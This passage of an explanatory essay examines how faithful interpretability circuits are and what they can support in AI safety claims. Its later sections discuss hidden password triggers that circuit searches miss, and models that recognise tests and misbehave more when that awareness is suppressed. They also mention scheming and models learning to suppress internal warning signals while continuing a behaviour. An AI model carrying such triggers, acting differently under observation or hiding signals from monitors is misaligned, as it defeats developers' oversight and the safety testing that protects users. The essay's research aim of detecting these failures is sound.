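This test suits the minimal-model view because the algorithm doesn't mention particular neurons, so networks with quite different parts can all pass it for the same algorithm. It also helps a mechanist, who wants to know which neurons carry which variable. But Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a failure may be the researcher's fault, since testing the wrong pairing of neurons and variables can miss structure that is there.

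Distributed alignment search reduces this problem by using gradient descent to find the pairing. It looks for directions in the activations, because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used it in 2023 to look for mechanisms in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

### When the mapping does the work

Geiger and colleagues also show that redescribing a system can create a variable that nothing in it computes separately. A system might compute the first check and the final answer but never the second check on its own. The second check is positive exactly when the other two values agree, so a researcher can relabel the values the system does compute and describe it as performing both checks. More algorithms will fit a system when researchers have more freedom to relabel its values.

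Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that with unlimited freedom the test rules out almost nothing, because under a few assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

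Roughly, the result holds because an unrestricted mapping can compute the algorithm itself. A layer's activations identify the input exactly, so the mapping can use them to compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then supply an activation that makes the network produce that output.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a one-variable algorithm for IOI on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping gave a nearly perfect match throughout training.

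One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not compute much. In the same experiment, linear mappings became more successful roughly as the model became more capable, so they did distinguish trained from untrained models. But there is good evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

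A better reply is to require the mapping to work on cases that weren't used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow. The IOI results support them, because the mapping failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared during fitting. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, so a mapping that worked on new names would still be evidence of a mechanism.

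### Parasite features

Even linear mappings can mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*. Their thought experiment starts with an ordinary language model that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output. A linear mapping can still make gender appear to control whether the model writes "is" or "are".

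Suppose the added neuron is −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", and the model's number signal is +1 for both because both are singular. The mapping treats a diagonal direction, which points equally toward "female" and "plural", as a single variable. The two sentences differ by 6 along gender but not along number. Copying only the diagonal component from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence moves the activations 3 toward "female" and 3 toward "plural", so the number signal falls from +1 to −2 and the model writes "are".

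Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a feature that joins a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. In real models, distributed alignment search found such features in a grammatical agreement task and in two-digit addition. The researchers conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear mappings.

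Testing on new sentences might not expose a parasite, because the gender neuron would respond to new nouns too. The parasite in the thought experiment is easier to detect because the model never writes "the woman are" without intervention. Copying the diagonal component from one sentence about a woman into another wouldn't produce "are" either, so the nonsense algorithm would fail on those pairs. An algorithm that gets every ordinary input right, as any sensible algorithm for addition does, is more worrying. A researcher would then have to show that the two directions are connected while the network runs normally.

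*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a general match, even an exact one, shows that the algorithm and the network agree under corresponding interventions, but not which part of the network represents which variable. That location is usually the main claim about a pruned circuit, and establishing it requires a stricter version of the test that assigns each variable its own separate group of parts.

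### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

The usual sufficiency test always removes everything outside the circuit, so a circuit search can exploit that one combination of ablations. Researchers working on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, tried to prevent this by removing random subsets of the components that an input supposedly doesn't need. Later they chose the subsets adversarially, to cause the most damage.

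This comes close to testing the condition for a harmless idealization, that ablating any set $Y$ of outside parts should leave the answer unchanged. The adversary looks for the set that raises the loss $L$ the most:

$$\max_{Y \,\subseteq\, \text{outside}} L(x; Y)$$

If even this loss is close to the intact network's, the outside parts don't matter for that input. The method should also prevent layer normalization from amplifying a weak signal, because many of the outside parts usually stay on and keep the activations near their normal size.

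Removing random subsets of the heads outside the subnetwork catches simple problems, such as two heads whose effects cancel. The usual test removes both heads and so misses the problem. If the researcher instead removes each head with probability one half, a quarter of the trials remove only the helpful head, which can make the answer wrong. But if the failure requires a specific combination of removed and kept heads among 20, a random trial has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. An adversarial search guided by gradients might find that combination quickly.

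An unrestricted adversary can break accurate circuits too. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant parts each raise or lower the logit difference by 0.01 at random. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3 in either direction. But an adversary that can choose which parts to remove for each input will remove only the roughly 500 that raise the logit difference, which lowers it by about 5. That is enough to break most circuits, even though the adversary has only exploited noise.

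The adversary must therefore choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. A part that helps by chance on one input will hurt on another, so most of the adversary's advantage disappears, but it would still expose a part that consistently matters. With a batch of 100 inputs, the best choice in this example would lower the logit difference by only about 0.4 on average.

Even with this restriction, the adversary could break the accurate circuit in the network that computes $A + B - B$ by ablating the $B$ node and leaving $-B$ in place. A researcher could also have the right parts, pass the test against the strongest adversary, and still be wrong about what the parts compute, because the test doesn't check their labels.

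### Comparing a circuit with chance

A circuit's score on any metric means little unless researchers know how other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this comparison into formal statistical tests of three claims: that a circuit preserves the model's behavior, that the behavior is localized in the circuit, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

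The study applied these tests to six published circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for unnecessary parts. But removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits barely affected how well they approximated the model. Extra edges undermine any claim that every edge in the diagram has a function, though they don't make the circuit false.

Li and colleagues picked eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of repeated symbols. They then gave the model short reports in ordinary English and asked which of two claims had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched in size and layer.

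In their main experiment on symbols, Li and colleagues drew 120 random sets in each run. A set chosen in advance would have a 1 in 121 chance, or about 0.8%, of outscoring all 120 by luck. But this calculation doesn't apply to a set that a search selected for its high score on the same prompts. Such a set would probably beat random ones even in an untrained network. The test in English is better evidence, because the search never used the English prompts.

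Tests that compare a circuit with alternatives help answer the objection that many circuits would do equally well, but only for the alternatives they sample. A circuit found by a second search that penalizes reusing the first circuit's edges is a much stronger alternative than a random set of heads.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with the network

Statistical tests cover the inputs that researchers sample, while a proof covers every input in a defined set. For an XOR network with four possible inputs, checking all four is a proof. Checking every input is infeasible for language models. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{70}$ different 15-token texts.

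The alternative is to prove a bound that holds for every input in some region. Suppose that replacing the parts outside the circuit with their averages never changes the logit difference by more than 0.4 in that region. If the circuit's own logit difference is always above 0.5 there, the network must give the same answers as the circuit. But easily computed bounds tend to loosen with depth. If each layer makes the bound twice as loose, it is 4,096 times too wide after 12 layers.

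A proof of this kind would show only that the outputs agree. It would strengthen the weakest test by covering every input in the region, but an imitation could still pass that test. To support a claim about mechanism, a proof would also have to cover interventions on the intermediate steps.

The theorems of Li and colleagues apply to a real language model, but they concern the search for important heads. One gives the number of prompt pairs needed to identify the $m$ heads with the largest average direct effects on the answer. With $n$ pairs and $H$ heads, every estimated effect is within

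$$\nu \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (2H/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true value, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $\nu$ describes how much a head's effect varies between pairs. The search is certain to pick the right heads if the last one included and the first one excluded differ by more than twice this error.

Pythia-410M has 384 heads, and the experiments used 48 examples of each condition for selection. At 95% confidence, the error is then about $0.63\,\nu$, so the right choice is guaranteed only if the two heads differ by at least about $1.27\,\nu$. If they differ by only $0.1\,\nu$, the same guarantee would take more than 7,700 pairs.

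Another theorem concerns a search that adds the best available head at each step. It guarantees that the resulting set reaches some fraction of the best possible score, but the guaranteed fraction is never more than about 63%. It assumes that adding a head never makes the set worse, and that heads don't contribute far more together than separately. The theorem concerns a simplified score, not the one the search actually maximizes, and in the experiments an extra head sometimes lowered that score. Even where the theorems apply, they show that a search found the heads with the largest effects, not that those heads make up the mechanism.

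The table gives the largest system in the studies described here for each test.

| Test | What passing establishes | Largest system |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | The circuit is one way to produce the network's outputs on the tested inputs | CodeLlama-13B, 13 billion parameters |
| Causal scrubbing | Performance survives the swaps that the hypothesis allows | GPT-2 small, on IOI, with mediocre results |
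| Causal abstraction | Answers change as the algorithm predicts, given a restricted kind of mapping | Alpaca, 7 billion parameters |
| Random or adversarial ablation | The outside parts don't matter in any combination tried | Language models split into weight components |
| Statistical tests | The circuit does better than the random alternatives sampled | Pythia-410M, 410 million parameters |
| Checking every input | The circuit and the network agree on every possible input | XOR networks with a handful of neurons |
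| Proofs about the search | The search finds the heads with the largest effects, if its assumptions hold | Pythia-410M, 384 attention heads |

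## What safety claims require of a circuit

How faithful a circuit has to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Take a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Its developer might want to make any of these claims:

- On requests like these, the chatbot refuses by means of a particular set of heads.
- It has no mechanism that turns refusal off, such as one that responds to a secret password.
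- It will refuse every request for help with a bomb, however the user words it.
- Deleting certain parts would remove an unwanted behavior, such as obeying the password.

A pruned subnetwork with frozen weights gives some support to the claim about which heads are responsible, but almost none to the claim that there is no password mechanism. Much of what people want to know about a dangerous system is whether a mechanism of some kind is absent.

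### Which mechanism the model uses

If the claim is that a model uses some mechanism on some set of inputs, a frozen-weights circuit identifies real parts that researchers can find again in the full network. It provides no evidence that those parts perform the same computation when the rest of the network is active, or that no other parts also perform it.

Even the list of parts in a circuit can depend on the search method. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 methods for finding circuits and several for scoring them. They ran six of the search methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and compared each method's highest-ranked parts with 15 of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. An attribution method recovered nine of the 15 heads. Its circuit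 scored 1.00 when the parts outside it took their values from a partner prompt, and 0.88 when they were set to zero. Another method, which traces how much each part contributes to the output, recovered none of the 15 heads, and 12 of its 15 highest-ranked parts were MLPs. Its circuit scored 0.89 with values from a partner prompt and 1.00 with zeros.

The two circuits may be less different than this suggests, because the comparison covers only each method's top choices. Wang and colleagues also didn't try to explain the MLPs, so a method that favors MLPs isn't necessarily wrong. But a researcher who had run only one of these methods would have seen good scores and had no sign that the other would give a different circuit.

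For some safety purposes this uncertainty doesn't matter much. Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to predict that the model would struggle with long nested lists, then confirmed this on the full model. That test established the weakness whether or not the circuit was faithful. A circuit that provides little reassurance can still help find failures, since anyone can check a suspected failure by trying to cause it. By Sullivan's criteria, using the same circuit to reassure people would be a new purpose that needs its own justification.

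### Why pruning deletes dormant behavior

Suppose the chatbot has a password mechanism, and the researcher searches for the refusal circuit using ordinary harmful requests, none of which contains the password. The password detector is inactive on all of them, so keeping it doesn't lower the loss. The best mask drops any part that lowers the loss by less than $\lambda$, the penalty for keeping it, and therefore leaves out the detector however small the penalty is.

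A few examples of the password wouldn't help much. If the password appears in one input per million and deleting the detector raises the loss on that input by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. The search would keep the detector only if $\lambda$ were smaller than that, and at such a low penalty it would also keep many other parts.

Methods that don't learn a mask have the same blind spot. The simplest attribution method in CircuitKIT scores the edge from part $u$ to part $v$ as

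$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the activations of $u$ on the two prompts of a pair and the derivative measures how sensitive the task metric $\mathcal{L}$ is to the input of $v$. A detector that is silent on both prompts has $x_u - x_u' = 0$, so all its edges score exactly zero.

The refusal circuit could therefore be identical in a chatbot with a password mechanism and in one without. The search correctly omits the password detector because it is irrelevant to ordinary requests, but this omission doesn't show that the network lacks a detector.

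A researcher who already knows the password can add it to the prompts and search again. That is a good way to test interpretability methods on networks with planted triggers, but it doesn't protect against triggers nobody has thought of. A dormant behavior might also use parts that the circuit keeps for other reasons. A head that helps with refusal on ordinary requests could do something different after the password, and a researcher who tested only ordinary requests wouldn't see it.

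Testing the full model is the obvious alternative, but random tests rarely find rare triggers. If a trigger appears in one input per million, the chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 tests is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. A 95% chance takes about three million tests. Circuit searches use far fewer inputs than that. Seth and colleagues found their IOI circuits with 256 examples, which would give a one-in-a-million trigger about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing.

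A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would receive the same trigger about 100 times a day. These figures apply only if the trigger turns up by chance, but someone who knows a trigger password can use it whenever they like.

### Proving something about every input

A claim about all inputs needs an argument that covers inputs nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) shows how understanding a network can shorten such an argument. It studies small transformers with one attention layer that report the largest of several numbers. Four whole numbers from 0 to 63 give $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number multiplies the required runs by 64.

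The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. In a simplified version of the argument, how clearly the right answer wins depends mainly on the largest number and the runner-up. The proof can then sort inputs into groups by those two numbers, of which there are at most 4,096, and consider only the worst case in each group. The network gets every input in a group right if

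$$g(\text{largest},\ \text{runner-up}) - r > 0$$

Here $g$ is the smallest lead, in logits, that the mechanism gives the right answer over any other, and $r$ is the most that the rest of the network could reduce that lead. The network's accuracy is at least the share of inputs in groups that pass.

The proof is short because it bounds the rest of the network only loosely, which makes $r$ larger. Suppose the rest of the network contributes 100 small terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.05. They mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 0.5. But a proof that doesn't treat the terms individually has to allow for all 100 counting against the correct answer, which makes $r$ equal to 5. If $g$ is 3, the network gets nearly every input right, but the proof guarantees nothing. A closer analysis of the terms would lower $r$ but lengthen the proof, until it was no shorter than running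 the network on every input.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. They found that a central obstacle was leftover errors with no structure, which compound from one step of the computation to the next.

This makes a proof a demanding test of an explanation. Wilson Wu and colleagues applied this test in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) to networks that combine permutations, for which earlier researchers had proposed conflicting algorithms. Neither earlier explanation gave them a useful bound. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. Another successor, *Modular addition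 without black-boxes* (2024), analyzed MLP layers, which Gross and colleagues had left out. It explained the MLP in a modular addition network as approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle under a curve. It used this explanation to bound the layer's behavior without evaluating the layer on every pair of numbers.

These proofs don't depend on ablation, because they concern the whole network as it normally runs. A pruned subnetwork could suggest what $g$ is, but it gives no information about $r$, which comes from the parts the search deleted.

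Even a good accuracy bound may not rule out a trigger. A proof that a network finds the largest number on at least 95% of 16.8 million inputs still allows about 840,000 failures, and a password that triggers bad behavior could be any one of them. To rule it out, the proof would have to show that the network behaves correctly on every input. Nobody is close to doing this for a language model, partly because the proof would need a precise definition of the behavior to exclude, and "help with a bomb" is far harder to define than "the largest number".

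### What happens when someone removes the parts

If a developer tries to remove a behavior by deleting the parts of its circuit, the behavior may remain. Backup heads can take over, as they did on the IOI task, and another circuit that shares few edges with the first may be able to produce the same behavior. A sufficiency score can't rule out either possibility.

Whether a circuit will keep a behavior can be just as hard to predict. Seth and colleagues looked for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, using 265 pairs of harmful and benign requests. They measured how strongly the model favored refusal over compliance, on a scale where 1 is the full model's score on harmful requests and 0 is its score on benign ones. The circuit kept 256 of the model's 364 parts. When the other 108 parts took their values from the benign request in each pair, the circuit scored 0.85.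 When they set those parts to zero, it scored −2.61, and the model favored complying with harmful requests.

A possible reason for the reversal is that the attribution formula gives a score of zero to any activation that is the same for harmful and benign requests, so the search can delete it. Interchange ablation leaves this shared information in place, but zero ablation removes it, and refusing may depend on it. The zeros may instead have disrupted the model more generally, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer who had pruned the model because of the 0.85 score would have released a model that helped with harmful requests. Many papers limit scores like the 0.85 to between 0 and 1, which would have made this reversal look like an ordinary failure.

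Seth and colleagues then tested whether a good patching score predicts the effect of permanently removing the parts that a method ranks lowest. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger chat model, on yes-or-no questions about short passages, and removed 30% of the model. One circuit-finding method preserved 98.6% of the original accuracy, the library's recommended default preserved 57.1%, and another method preserved 50.2%, slightly less than random removal. The original model was right 75.5% of the time, so the last method left an accuracy of about 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

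Across ten ranking methods, the correlation between the patching score and the accuracy preserved was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. So the methods whose circuits looked most faithful under patching tended to preserve the least accuracy after pruning.

That number should be read with caution, partly because several of the ten methods weren't designed to find circuits. One of them, which ranks parts by the size of their weights, got a high patching score even though it used no information about the task and produced a broken model. This is as much evidence that the patching test is easy when a circuit keeps 70% of the model as it is evidence about circuits. The result also comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues present it as a single case rather than an estimate of how the two usually relate.

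Their other experiments had different results. When they stored most of the model at lower numerical precision and protected the parts that each method ranked highest, the patching score predicted the results poorly (a correlation of 0.23), but the zero-ablation score did fairly well (0.73). This makes some sense, because rounding errors affect everything a part carries, including whatever the two prompts share. Retraining only the top-ranked 30% of the weights worked no better on average than retraining a random 30%.

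I would expect a claim about removal to need a test of that particular removal, on the model that the developer will actually use.

Such a test should also include attempts to bring the behavior back, for instance with new prompts or a little retraining, because a backup that was idle before the removal may become active after it.

### How much understanding safety work needs

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing explanations good enough for claims like these. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao, first author on the weight-sparse transformer paper, gives two main reasons. First, behavior alone often can't distinguish between hypotheses that matter, such as whether or not a model is scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others). He compares studying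 behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a real debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Second, future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones. He also acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible. His evidence of progress is that the IOI circuit needed over two dozen whole attention heads, while the sparse circuits explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels.

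The weight-sparse transformer paper proposes studying a small slice of an existing model by using bridges to tie a sparse model to it on a narrow set of inputs. It suggests deception and refusal as candidates. This could make claims about which mechanism a model uses much more convincing, provided that the bridged model really computes in the same way. It wouldn't do much for claims that a model lacks a mechanism, because researchers would have to choose the inputs. If they trained the sparse model on known examples of deception, nothing in that training would make it reproduce a kind of deception missing from those examples.

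Neel Nanda, whose work on modular addition is one of the field's best-known successes, argued instead for starting from a concrete safety problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers then find a task on which they can measure progress and use the simplest method that works. Their leading example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognized when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this awareness, suppressed them, and repeated the tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The researchers did not need a circuit to learn something important about how far to trust the tests.

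On the pragmatic view, even a perfect circuit is worth having only if it is useful for something, such as helping engineers find failures. A circuit has to be faithful enough to beat the alternatives at that job, but it can be partly wrong.

A commenter on Gao's post argued against the ambitious goal. Answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which the commenter thinks is infeasible. Weaker arguments also face problems, because networks contain backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. The commenter doubts that research relying on these weaker arguments should still be called "ambitious".

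Another commenter defended the ambitious program by pointing to a limitation of the pragmatic one. If developers train a model until some internal warning signal disappears, the model may learn to suppress the signal while continuing the behavior. A deeper understanding of the model might be more reliable under such training, though nobody has shown that it would be.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers can check their results without knowing the mechanism. They can when someone can trigger the failure on purpose, and the pragmatic approach then seems clearly more useful for the effort it takes. But when a model behaves well in every test and might not elsewhere, it is unclear whether researchers can trust the tests that would validate a pragmatic method. Gao's standard is the right one in that case, though he says no current technique meets it.

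### What developers' risk reports rely on

Developers already have to make arguments about hidden misbehavior, and circuits play little visible part in those arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the danger from misalignment, which is model behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

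One of the report's main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim of absence in four ways: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. None of the claims, as Anthropic words them, refers to a circuit.

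Anthropic is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but not that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. This caution is appropriate because a password mechanism would fall into this category. The report also lists among its limitations that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

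Interpretability does contribute to the testing behind such arguments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that it had experimented with interpretability methods to learn why the model behaves as it does and, eventually, to catch problems that standard tests might miss. This is close to Nanda's program, which uses knowledge of a model's internals to improve the tests but still bases the argument on the test results.

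METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In another METR review a year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

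Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't examine the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims, so a safety argument based on limited capabilities doesn't require knowing the model's mechanisms. But this argument weakens as models become more capable. Developers will then need better evidence that dangerous mechanisms are absent or that safeguards will contain them. A circuit that omits components that were inactive during the search can't provide evidence that dangerous mechanisms are absent.
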